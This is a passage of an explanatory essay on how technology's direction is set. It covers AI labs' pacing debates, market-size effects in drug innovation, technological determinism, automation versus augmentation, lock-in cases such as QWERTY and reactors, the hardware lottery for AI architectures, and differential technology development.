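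Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the hiring effect is real. But to lead on safety, Anthropic also competes to build the most capable systems, and he thinks its success encourages others to do both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers that a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic could set an example from second place without pushing the frontier forward.

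Other critics suspect commercial motives. Nolan observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that they seemed to be competing to look most attentive to safety without slowing enough to lose customers. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. It announced the delay eleven days later, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

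Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. That fits the suspicion that Anthropic gave up little. It also fits Amodei's theory, which depends on rivals having reason to copy a practice, as they do when the market rewards it. Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead, and the clearest is probably the chatbot it held back in 2022. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act as it does.

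A company's motive for delaying matters less for the pace than how long a delay customers and investors will reward. They may well pay for a six-week delay that reassures them. Nobody has yet tested whether they would pay for one long enough to let a competitor take the market, and Anthropic's experience with its first chatbot is not encouraging. Amodei doesn't rely on example alone either. In the same essay, he asks Congress for a law that would set a speed limit for every company.

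## Who decides which technologies get built?

A company that delays a model changes when a technology arrives, but many groups care more about which technologies arrive, and would welcome fast progress if it brought tools that suited them. Nobody is responsible for choosing which technologies get built. Companies pick their projects one at a time, mostly based on what they expect to sell, and the direction of technology is the combined result of those choices.

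### Inventors follow the money

Inventors work on the kinds of technology that promise the most profit, a process economists call *directed technical change*. Acemoglu's 2002 paper of that name describes two forces behind it. The *market size effect* draws inventors towards technologies that many people can use. The *price effect* draws them towards technologies that get more out of scarce resources, because those resources are expensive.

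Market size and prices can affect the incentive to develop a technology in opposite ways. If a country trains more engineers, more people can use a tool made for engineers, but the things engineers make become cheaper, so the tool's maker earns less per user. When employers can easily replace engineers with other workers, prices change little and the market size effect outweighs the price effect.

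Designing a product costs the same however many people buy it, which puts small markets at a disadvantage. Suppose a product costs 50 million to design and then earns 100 from each customer, and 10 percent of the 3 million customers want a different version from everybody else. The majority's version would bring in 270 million. The minority's version would bring in 30 million, so a company would lose 20 million by designing it, and it doesn't get designed even though it accounts for a tenth of the demand.

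A company needs 500,000 customers to break even on a new version, whatever fraction of the market they make up. That is a sixth of a market of 3 million and a twelfth of a market of 6 million, so a minority with a constant 10 percent share would get its version if the market grew from 3 million to 6 million. In the smaller market, its 300,000 members could get their version by paying about 167 each instead of 100. A company that already sells the majority's version has even less reason to design another, since some of the minority will buy the existing one anyway. If half of the 300,000 would, a new version adds only 15 million to the company's income.

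Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, build a model of the drug industry on this idea. The company with the best drug for a disease earns a yearly profit π (pi) until somebody discovers a better one, and a discovery costs *c* on average. If better drugs arrive at a rate of *n* per year and the interest rate is *r*, owning the best drug is worth π/(*r* + *n*). Companies keep joining the search until that value has fallen to *c*, which gives

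new drugs per year = π/*c* − *r*

The profit from a drug is proportional to the total income of the people who need it. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, a discovery costs 500 million, and the best drug would earn 450 million a year from one group of patients and 50 million from another. The first group gets 0.85 new drugs a year and the second gets 0.05, so the second group provides a tenth of the profit but gets only about 6 percent of the new drugs. If a discovery costs a billion, the first group still gets two new drugs every five years, but the second gets none.

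### How strongly does the market steer invention?

The theory is hard to test because good products also create large markets. If heart drugs sell well and companies keep inventing more of them, the sales may have caused the inventions or the other way round. Acemoglu and Linn got around this by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out how much people of each age used each type of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how the potential market changed as the population aged. The baby boomers were born decades before the drugs were invented, so the inventions could not have caused these changes in the market.

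As the baby boomers aged, fewer new drugs appeared for the young and more for the middle-aged. When the potential market for a type of drug was 1 percent larger, about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs entered it. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4 to 6 percent. A 1 percent larger potential market also went with about 4 percent more actual sales, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales. Companies also seemed to plan for the market 10 to 20 years ahead.

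Later work found a much weaker effect. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and estimated that a 10 percent larger expected market brings about 2.3 percent more new drugs. Doubling the market would bring only about 17 percent more, while Acemoglu and Linn's result implies about twice as many. Dubois and colleagues think a weak effect is plausible because approval has become more expensive and companies may have already found the easiest drugs. In their 2003 working paper, Acemoglu and Linn found no statistically significant link between market size and patents, though patents are hard to match to types of drug.

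The lower estimate is probably the safer guide to how much a growing market speeds up invention. This effect doesn't help small groups much, because Dubois and colleagues also calculate that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to support one new chemical entity (a drug with a new active substance). A group of patients who could bring in $250 million would support a tenth of a drug on average.

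Patients in poor countries can be left with few new drugs for their diseases. From 2000 to 2011, neglected diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness caused 10.5 percent of the world's disease burden, measured in years of healthy life lost. Of the 336 new chemical entities that companies and researchers brought to market in those years, four were for these diseases, according to Malan, Lasseur and colleagues (2024) in *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*.

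People with neglected diseases have little money, so their share of the sickness is much larger than their share of resources. Lexchin (2024), in *Profits First, Health Second*, compares them with people who have rare diseases, many of whom live in rich countries. In 2021, drug companies spent about $100 on research for each person with a rare disease and $0.58 for each person with a neglected one. Other funders, mainly governments and charities, paid for six-sevenths of the research on neglected diseases. Marijn Dekkers, then head of the drug company Bayer, said of one of its cancer drugs that "we developed this product for Western patients who can afford this product".

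Tropical diseases are sometimes harder to treat, but that does not always explain why treatments arrive late. Moxidectin, now a treatment for river blindness, was sold as an animal medicine for years before regulators approved it for people in 2018. Getting that approval required a nonprofit, the World Health Organization and a drug company to cooperate.

### Competition selects the technologies that win

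Societies often end up with technologies they dislike, which profit doesn't explain, though it explains much of what companies build. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics mostly use the term to dismiss an argument, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of the view in 2015. In his account, people choose their technologies freely, but military and economic competition determines which groups prosper. Over time, the groups that survive are those that adopted the technologies that gave them an advantage.

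Suppose one of ten equal-sized firms adopts a technology that the other nine dislike, and it grows 5 percent a year faster than they do. It will have 56 percent of the market after fifty years and 94 percent after a hundred, even if none of the others changes its mind about the technology. To avoid this, the other nine may adopt the technology too, and each then keeps its tenth of the market. So a group with a constant share may have kept it by giving up its choice of technology.

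Some evidence on countries fits this account. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by others. They find that adoption is faster when power is spread among more states, and that changes in adoption follow changes in the distribution of power. JOP Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* reports that non-Western countries have adopted new weapons much faster than other new technology since at least 1850. One would expect this if refusing new weapons led to military defeat sooner than refusing other technology led to a loss of market share. However, the world's distribution of power changes slowly, so the evidence covers only a few historical periods and can't rule out other explanations.

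Japan's neglect of firearms under the shoguns fits as well, since Japan had little military competition until Perry's ships arrived. Sweden's decision not to build an atomic bomb is a harder case. Swedish scientists began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in the 1950s the head of the armed forces publicly asked for them. Sweden had uranium and an advanced arms industry, and the Soviet Union was just across the Baltic Sea. Yet the government let the project wind down in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. No rival conquered Sweden, and its economy did well.

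A defender of Dafoe could reply that giving up the bomb was the competitive choice for Sweden, because bombs would have taken money from the air force, officers expected American help in a war, and nuclear weapons might have made the country a target. All of this may be true, but if whatever a surviving country did counts as the competitive choice, no case could disprove the theory. The theory needs to specify beforehand which refusals will put a country at a competitive disadvantage, and how soon.

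Dafoe limits the claim, allowing that people's own choices may explain much about a single society over a few decades, while competition explains more about the whole world over a longer time. On that reading, Sweden could go without nuclear weapons even though the world as a whole could not. Sweden was still within range of other countries' weapons, and it built shelters for millions of people.

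### Replacing workers or assisting them

AI developers can design systems to do people's jobs or to make people better at them, a choice that affects most workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that companies invest too little in the second kind. They blame the incentives of firms and developers, an ideology that favours automation, and path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones.

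An invented example shows how incentives can favor technology that replaces workers. A hospital can buy a system that replaces clerks or one that makes nurses more skilled, and each is worth 1 million a year. The first saves the hospital 1 million in wages, so the hospital will pay up to that much for it. The second lets nurses win raises worth 400,000, so the hospital will pay only up to 600,000. If either would cost a developer 800,000 a year to provide, only the system that replaces clerks gets built. The developer receives none of the nurses' gain and bears none of the loss to clerks who can't find another job.

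The line between the two kinds of AI is not always clear. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technological change and find that only one, the creation of new tasks for people, is clearly good for workers. A tool that lets a beginner do an expert's work, for example, helps the beginner but makes the expert's skill less valuable. The economist Joshua Gans (in *wtf is pro worker ai*) reasonably doubts that anyone knows what the label "pro-worker AI" means, but a developer can still decide whether a system should need a person.

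Most of the evidence suggests that developers lean towards technologies that replace workers. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) found that the vast majority of AI patents concern predictable work that one person does alone, which is the sort of task that suits automation. This evidence is indirect, because a tool for predictable work can also help the person who does it.

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations and had AI experts judge which tasks AI could do. Workers mostly preferred an equal partnership with AI. The researchers then matched the tasks to start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in young technology companies. Their group, the Stanford SALT Lab, reports that 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

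Whether 41 percent is a lot depends on how many tasks workers want to keep. If they wanted to keep half of all tasks, 41 percent would mean that start-ups were slightly avoiding those tasks. Investors have no particular reason to care which tasks workers want to keep, since employers pay for the software. MIT Sloan observes that much corporate adoption of AI aims to do existing work faster, cheaper or with fewer people.

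Researchers' habits may also affect which technologies get built. AI developers compete for high scores on standard tests, and tests that models take without human help favor models that work alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) therefore proposes tests of how much people and AI achieve together. If this explanation is right, the people who write the tests influence the direction of AI in a way that has little to do with their wealth.

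Studies of how people use AI seem to contradict each other. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that users simply handed Claude a task in 39 percent of conversations, up from 27 percent in late 2024. For the first time, automation was more common than *augmentation*, the economists' term for AI assisting people. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) classified 78.7 percent of the 3,364 combinations of task and style of use it analysed in Anthropic's data as augmentation.

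Much of the gap comes from "feedback loops", in which the AI does the task and the user reports what went wrong. They make up 32.5 of the 78.7 percentage points counted as augmentation, but Anthropic counts them as automation. Moving them to automation lowers augmentation to about 46 percent and raises automation to about 54, which is close to what Anthropic reports.

These numbers come from a general system that can replace or assist, depending on the user. That weakens the comparison with drugs, since nobody has to design a separate model for each purpose. Adapting an existing model might cost 5 million, compared with 50 million to design a product from scratch. In the earlier example, a group would then need less than 2 percent of the customers to get its own version, but it would still have to build on a model whose abilities other people had chosen.

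### What refusing to buy achieves

A group that dislikes the technologies on offer can decline to buy them. In the example of the 3 million customers, the majority's version costs 50 million to design and earns 270 million from the majority alone, so the minority's refusal cannot stop it. A boycott by a tenth of the customers works only if the product was barely worth making, with sales of, say, 54 million against the same design cost. The minority is also too small to get its own version built, and refusing to buy the majority's version does not change that.

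People who refuse a technology, like those who adopt it slowly, still feel its effects, often through prices. Suppose a bookkeeper charges 500 for ten hours' work, and competitors using AI begin to offer the same accounts for 200. The bookkeeper can refuse to use AI but must match that price to keep the customers, and so earns 20 an hour instead of 50. The town could keep outside competitors out, but each of its businesses would then pay 300 more for its accounts than rivals elsewhere.

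Keeping AI out of civilian life may harm a country's national security almost as much as keeping it out of weapons. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, which had broad military effects, largely through the rest of the economy. If AI works the same way, a country that bought AI weapons but kept AI out of its factories would have a weaker army than if it had allowed both, though perhaps only after decades.

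Technology's effects on culture are harder to measure but easy to recognise. People who never learned to drive still live in towns where the shops have moved out to the main road. Parents who choose a school because it bans AI can keep it out of the classroom, but they can't control whether their children's future universities and employers will expect them to use it.

### Law, culture and luck

Many historians and economists think that accounts like these leave too little room for other influences. *Guns and Government*, which compares Europe with Japan, describes critics who reject gunpowder as the main cause of political change in either place. They prefer explanations with many causes and accept little of the simpler one, though they acknowledge its popularity. The same weapon reached both regions, but very different governments followed. Even if competition forces everyone to adopt a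 technology, they may still be able to choose how to use it.

Science and luck also affect which technologies get built. In Acemoglu and Linn's own model, companies do more research where discoveries are cheap, whatever the size of the market. Acemoglu and Linn also mention that Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and chest pain, and that personal computers developed even though many leading figures in computing had expected almost no demand for them.

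Governments can change which technologies are profitable to develop. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears, which became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. In the following decade, prices barely changed and efficiency rose sharply, which the researchers attribute to higher energy prices. A tax on energy could have a similar effect. Acemoglu and Linn also cite the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that companies began more vaccine trials after three changes in American policy made vaccines more profitable.

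The strongest example of policy directing research toward a small group's needs is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs against rare diseases. Patients with a rare disease are a small market, yet companies now spend far more on research per patient for rare diseases than for neglected ones. Legislators had sympathy for these patients, and the law cost most voters little. Similar schemes have done less for other groups. Malan and colleagues report limited success for vouchers that promise companies a faster review of another drug if they develop one for a neglected disease.

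Such laws have more effect when they cover a large market. The United States accounted for about 40 percent of the world's drug sales in 2000, so its law changed which drugs companies everywhere found worth developing. If a country with 1 percent of world sales passed the same law, its patients would still mostly receive drugs that companies had developed for other markets.

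## How do other people's early choices narrow later options?

Technologies change as people use them. Customers find faults for the makers to fix, suppliers start producing parts, and schools teach people the skills. Economists say that a technology has *increasing returns* if it becomes better, cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as engineers run out of good places for dams. When returns are increasing, the first people to choose a technology affect which options are worth choosing later.

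The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and can drive on either side of the road. At first, some keep left and others keep right. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, joining it is safer, and eventually everybody does. The drivers' preferences wouldn't be enough to predict the winning side, because the outcome might depend on a chance event, such as a dog running into the road.

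### Two groups and two technologies

Arthur modeled this idea, and the model is best known from the article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People from two groups arrive in random order, and each permanently adopts technology A or B. Suppose members of group A value technology A 2 units more than B, members of group B value technology B 2 units more than A, and each earlier adopter of a technology makes it worth 0.1 more to the next person.

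If technology A is 20 adopters ahead, its popularity is worth 2 units, which exactly cancels a group B member's preference for technology B. We assume that people stick with their own group's technology in a tie. When A is 21 ahead, its popularity is worth 2.1 units, so members of group B choose it too. From then on, everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. This is *lock-in*, a state in which no single adopter would gain by switching to another technology, even if all would gain by switching together.

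Until lock-in, A's lead follows a random walk, rising by one whenever a member of group A arrives and falling by one whenever a member of group B does. If the groups are equally large, each technology wins half the time. The square of the lead grows by one per adoption on average and has to reach 21 × 21, so lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average. If early luck puts A 10 ahead, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 74 percent, although nobody's preferences have changed.

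Now suppose that one group makes up only a share *s* of the people arriving, and that a technology needs a lead of *N* to win. For every order of arrivals in which the smaller group wins, there is a mirror image with the groups swapped, in which it loses. The winning order has *N* more arrivals from the smaller group than from the larger one, and the mirror image has *N* more from the larger group. The mirror image is therefore more likely by a factor of ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^*N*, which gives

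chance that the smaller group's technology wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^*N*)

This is a special case of the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which also covers contests where one side starts ahead. If the group holds a steady 40 percent share and the required lead is 21, the factor is 1.5^21, or about 5,000, so the group's technology wins about once in 5,000 runs.

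If each side prefers its own technology by only 0.45 units, a lead of 5 is enough. The factor falls to 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and the smaller group wins about 12 percent of the time. Weaker preferences on both sides help the smaller group because luck has more influence on a short contest.

| Group's share of adopters | Chance of winning if a lead of 21 is needed | Chance of winning if a lead of 5 is needed |
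|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 1.5% | 27% |
| 40% | 0.02% | 12% |
| 25% | about 1 in 10 billion | 0.4% |

In this model, a group's chance of success is nowhere near proportional to its share, except when the two groups are equal. Timing can matter far more than share. If a group provides only 21 of the first thousand adopters, but those 21 arrive first, its technology wins every time. Governments have sometimes bought or subsidised a technology early to steer adoption towards it, as with solar power.

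Changing the outcome afterwards is much harder. When A is 100 adopters ahead, its popularity is worth 10 units, so a member of group B would need a subsidy of more than 8 units to choose B. Each further adopter of A raises the required subsidy by 0.1 units.

Arthur points out that two competing technologies can both survive if the benefits of having more users level off. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton. Arthur's model leaves out people who wait before choosing, and companies that own a technology and cut its price to win customers.

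### Was the keyboard a mistake?

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters on his typewriter by trial and error so that the metal type bars would clash less often, and in 1873 the gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon offered other layouts, including one with ten letters in the home row that could spell more than 70 percent of English words.

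Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its first users learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then had reason to buy the layout most typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He was comparing it with the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s, and he relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster typing supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

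*Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), a magazine version of a 1990 article, by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, criticizes that evidence. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout, and their average speed rose by 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who got more training on QWERTY, improved by 28 percent. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while it compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of their last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement almost in half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

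Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout trained for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists who kept practising on QWERTY.

This test was small, and its subjects already knew QWERTY. If retraining them isn't worthwhile, that fits David's story of habits that are expensive to change and the view that QWERTY is a good layout equally well. Studies of hand and finger movements avoid this problem, and they found differences of only a few percentage points. Dvorak's layout may be slightly better, but there is little reason to think the world is losing much by not using it.

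QWERTY could still have won by chance even if it did little harm. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory to test claims about the keyboard's origins and found strong support for David's arguments. Liebowitz and Margolis argue, however, that QWERTY had real competition. In August 1888, for example, Thomas Osborne typed 126 words a minute on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout.

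### Harmless and costly path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, complain that economists use "path dependence" for very different situations. They distinguish three, which they number by degree:

- First-degree path dependence is harmless. The direction in which clock hands turn is an example. Arthur mentions a clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral whose hands ran the other way, a convention that disappeared after about 1550.
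- Second-degree path dependence is costly, but people could not have known better when they chose.
- Third-degree path dependence is costly and avoidable. People knew, or could have known, that another path was better, and had a feasible way to take it.

They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they doubt that it happens often. Their argument uses one of Arthur's own examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and is better for everyone once more than thirty people use it. If people arrive one by one and look only at what they would get today, they all choose A. If they can foresee the later payoffs, they can all choose B. If only B's owner can foresee them, the owner can pay the first customers to choose B and earn the money back later.

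Their main case is the contest between two videotape formats. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS went on sale there in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. Its larger cassette held more tape, and customers cared a lot about recording time, so Sony's head start did not produce lock-in.

Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments from 2009 by economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product. Still, people in a laboratory have not spent years learning the old product or building a business around it. The argument from ownership also has limits, because Sony and its rivals could subsidise their own formats, but nobody owns a convention such as driving on the left.

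These arguments are about whether the economy as a whole ends up with the worse technology, but a group also cares about whether it ends up with the one it prefers. Suppose A and B are equally good, the two groups are equally large, and A wins by luck. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this harmless, yet every later member of group B gets 2 units less than if B had won. Group B may be as rich as before and may even be glad that everyone uses the same technology, but it did not get to choose which one.

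### How the US Navy chose the world's reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel. Cowan (1990) writes in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that experts considered this design inferior to others, and attributes its success largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. When electricity companies began ordering reactors in large numbers, engineers already had years of experience with light water.

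In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Light-water designs prevailed instead, and newer types have had trouble catching up with them. Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance* still described light-water designs as dominant in 2025.

The Navy accounted for a tiny part of the eventual demand for reactors, and its needs differed from a power company's. In Arthur's model, it would be among the first 21 people to arrive. It is less clear that light water was the worse choice, because nobody built enough of the other designs to compare them fairly. Cowan explains this with a later model in which each trial of a technology improves it and also makes people surer of what it can do, so buyers may stop testing the alternatives too early. A government that paid for more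 trials might have found a better design, or might have spent a lot of money confirming that light water was fine.

### Chips that suit one kind of model

Companies developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, but the chips are also very good at large, regular calculations on tables of numbers. The *transformer*, the design behind nearly all large language models since 2017, consists mostly of such calculations. In 2021, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of luck the "hardware lottery", meaning that a research idea may succeed because it suits existing chips and software. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a design that trains efficiently then attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, until its dominance can seem inevitable.

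Some competing designs get much less out of the same chips. Graph neural networks pass information only between connected items, through many small, scattered calculations. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these models take orders of magnitude longer to train than transformers on current hardware, except when the network of items is very sparse or enormous. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore run far fewer experiments on them.

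Building an unconventional chip is risky. In 2014, IBM introduced TrueNorth, a chip modelled loosely on the brain, with a million artificial neurons that ran on 70 milliwatts, far less power than a light bulb. But *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) notes that investment in specialised hardware has paid off only when people expected its use to last for more than three years. Few researchers develop models for a chip that is hard to get, and few companies manufacture a chip without successful models. The Dvorak keyboard had the same problem, because few typists learned a layout that few typewriters used, which gave manufacturers little reason to make more of them.

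Software also ties developers to existing chips. Most researchers who use AI to simulate atoms and molecules rely on Nvidia's GPUs, which *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) attributes to the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and of the open-source tools around it. Google, Amazon and other companies make their own AI chips, which can be a better choice for running one kind of model on a huge scale. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), these chips are less flexible and tie their users to one company's software, so GPUs remain the default for training.

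Old chips are only a small obstacle to switching, because the stock of AI compute turns over so fast that a new type of chip could become a large part of the total within a few years. Software and skills are a more lasting obstacle, as they were with typewriters, but AI systems that write code should make it easier to move programs from one chip to another. Programmers are also writing libraries that work on any chip, which further reduces the risk of getting locked in to one type.

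### New designs on the same chips

The original transformer compares every *token* (a word or piece of a word) with all the others, a process called *attention*, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. *The End of Transformers?* (October 2025) surveyed designs that need less computation and examined whether they might soon challenge the transformer's seven-year dominance.

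Alternatives that need less computation have already replaced much of the attention in some models. Mamba, one of the main alternatives, reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, so its computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. The Frontair View's *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is* reports that Nvidia's model Nemotron-H uses Mamba-style layers in place of 92 percent of its attention layers. The model runs up to three times as fast as comparable transformers and is at least as accurate on standard tests. *What Comes After LLMs?* reports that the Chinese company Alibaba adopted another method that needs less computation for its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026.

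Another change, the *mixture of experts*, spread even faster. It divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026), more than 60 percent of frontier models released in 2025 use this method.

People who follow these designs disagree about how much has changed. *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure* finds that the leading models of early 2026 split into at least three camps over how to handle long texts. The Integrated Intelligence's *At the base, the architecture wars are over* argues that the leading open models share one broad recipe, and that Mamba and its relatives survive as parts inside transformers rather than as replacements. Both descriptions are fair. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for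 Open-Weight LLMs* describes a typical compromise in Trinity, a model by the company Arcee, which has three layers that look back over only about 4,000 tokens for each layer that compares all the tokens in a text.

Lock-in is weak at this level because switching is easy. Developers train new models every few months, the same text can train any of these designs, and customers rarely know or care which one they are using. In Arthur's terms, each earlier adopter adds much less than 0.1 to a design's value, so a modest improvement can outweigh a large lead in adoption.

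The new designs succeeded on the old chips, though. Mamba's second version recast its calculations to use the matrix hardware in GPUs. A mixture of experts also runs on ordinary GPUs. Developers can change a model's design quite freely if it still consists of calculations that today's chips do well. A design that needs a different kind of chip faces a much greater obstacle, and nobody knows whether we are missing anything important as a result. *The Giant Hippocampus* cautions that the hardware lottery doesn't prove that the losing designs were better.

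### General agents and narrow tools

Some people would prefer AI to be a set of narrow tools, each made for one job, instead of general agents that can do almost anything on a computer. Increasing returns favor general agents because they attract users from every field.

Suppose a hospital prefers a narrow diagnostic tool to a general agent by 2 units. Thirty other hospitals already use the tool, and each adds 0.1 units to its value, so the tool leads by 5 units. Sixty law firms, banks and software companies use the general agent. If each of them also adds 0.1 units to the agent's value for the hospital, the agent gains 6 units and the hospital chooses it, even though none of those companies considered hospitals when choosing the agent. If each company adds only half as much value as another hospital does, the agent gains only 3 units and the hospital chooses the narrow tool.

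It is hard to say how much agents' improvement in one field carries over to others, and it probably varies a lot. Agents have had the most to build on in programming, because programmers already keep their work in text files and have automatic tests that an agent can run. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that such existing skills, code and working environments influence which kinds of agent succeed, and calls this the "software engineering lottery". It recommends open development environments, European benchmarks and research into alternative kinds of agent, so that Europe doesn't depend entirely on tools that others have designed.

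Narrow tools can still do well where general agents are a poor substitute. Researchers who simulate atoms build their own models but run them on chips that Nvidia designs mainly for much larger customers. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* advises them to agree on a small set of calculations they all need and approach chipmakers together, because separate requests from each group have much less effect.

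## Can a small group steer technology in a safer direction?

The US Navy steered the world's power companies towards one kind of reactor without meaning to. A small group might deliberately steer development towards technologies that make other technologies less dangerous. This strategy, usually called *differential technology development*, aims to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones so that protection arrives first.

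In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed steering technology in a safer direction because he expected some people to break bans. If a technology would be very profitable and does not require rare materials or a big factory, someone will probably make it even if most countries ban it. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work even if a few factories break it, because they do little damage, but one violation of a ban on self-replicating weapons could destroy humanity. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

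Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, applied the idea to technology policy in general. They contrast technologies that increase a risk with three kinds that reduce it. Anders Sandberg, one of the five co-authors, gives examples in a chapter of his own (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*):

- A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. Permissive action links, for example, are locks that keep people without the code from arming a nuclear weapon.
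- A defensive technology leaves the risky one alone and reduces the harm it does, as seat belts do for cars.
- A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Sandbrink and colleagues regard the idea as just one way to find policies that governments should then examine more broadly. It works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and the researchers find that both are sometimes possible.

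### Does everything get built in the end?

Some people think steering is futile because somebody will eventually build whatever is possible. Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is a version of this idea. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. Sandberg notes that nobody will ever build most possible machines because there are far too many of them. He also points out that the conjecture more or less denies path dependence over the very long run. QWERTY could last for centuries without contradicting the conjecture, provided that people eventually became able to type as fast as any keyboard allows.

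Even if the conjecture is true, the order in which technologies arrive can determine how much harm they do. Sandberg imagines a history in which all the same technologies were invented, but vaccines came before ocean crossings. Nothing obvious rules that out, since Chinese doctors were inoculating people against smallpox by 1549. That order might have spared the Americas their epidemics.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom adds that a society may get better at handling dangerous inventions over time, which is a reason to delay the most dangerous ones. Speeding up all technology equally does not have this benefit. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes Paul Christiano's remark that replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the 19th century much nicer, but the same things would have happened a hundred years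 sooner.

The same introduction quotes Bostrom's reply to scientists who say that cutting funding for risky research is pointless because others will do the work anyway. He points out that they almost never use this argument against increases in their funding, although it would apply equally well. He suggests two explanations. One is self-interest. The other is that a country may gain a little by being first with a technology that harms everybody, so if it believes the harm is coming regardless, it may as well take the gain. If every country reasons this way, together they can cause a harm that each believed would happen without it.

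### Closing a two-year gap

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and the protection against it in year 12. In the two years between, the chance of disaster is 5 percent a year. The chance of getting through both years is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, so the gap carries a risk of about 10 percent.

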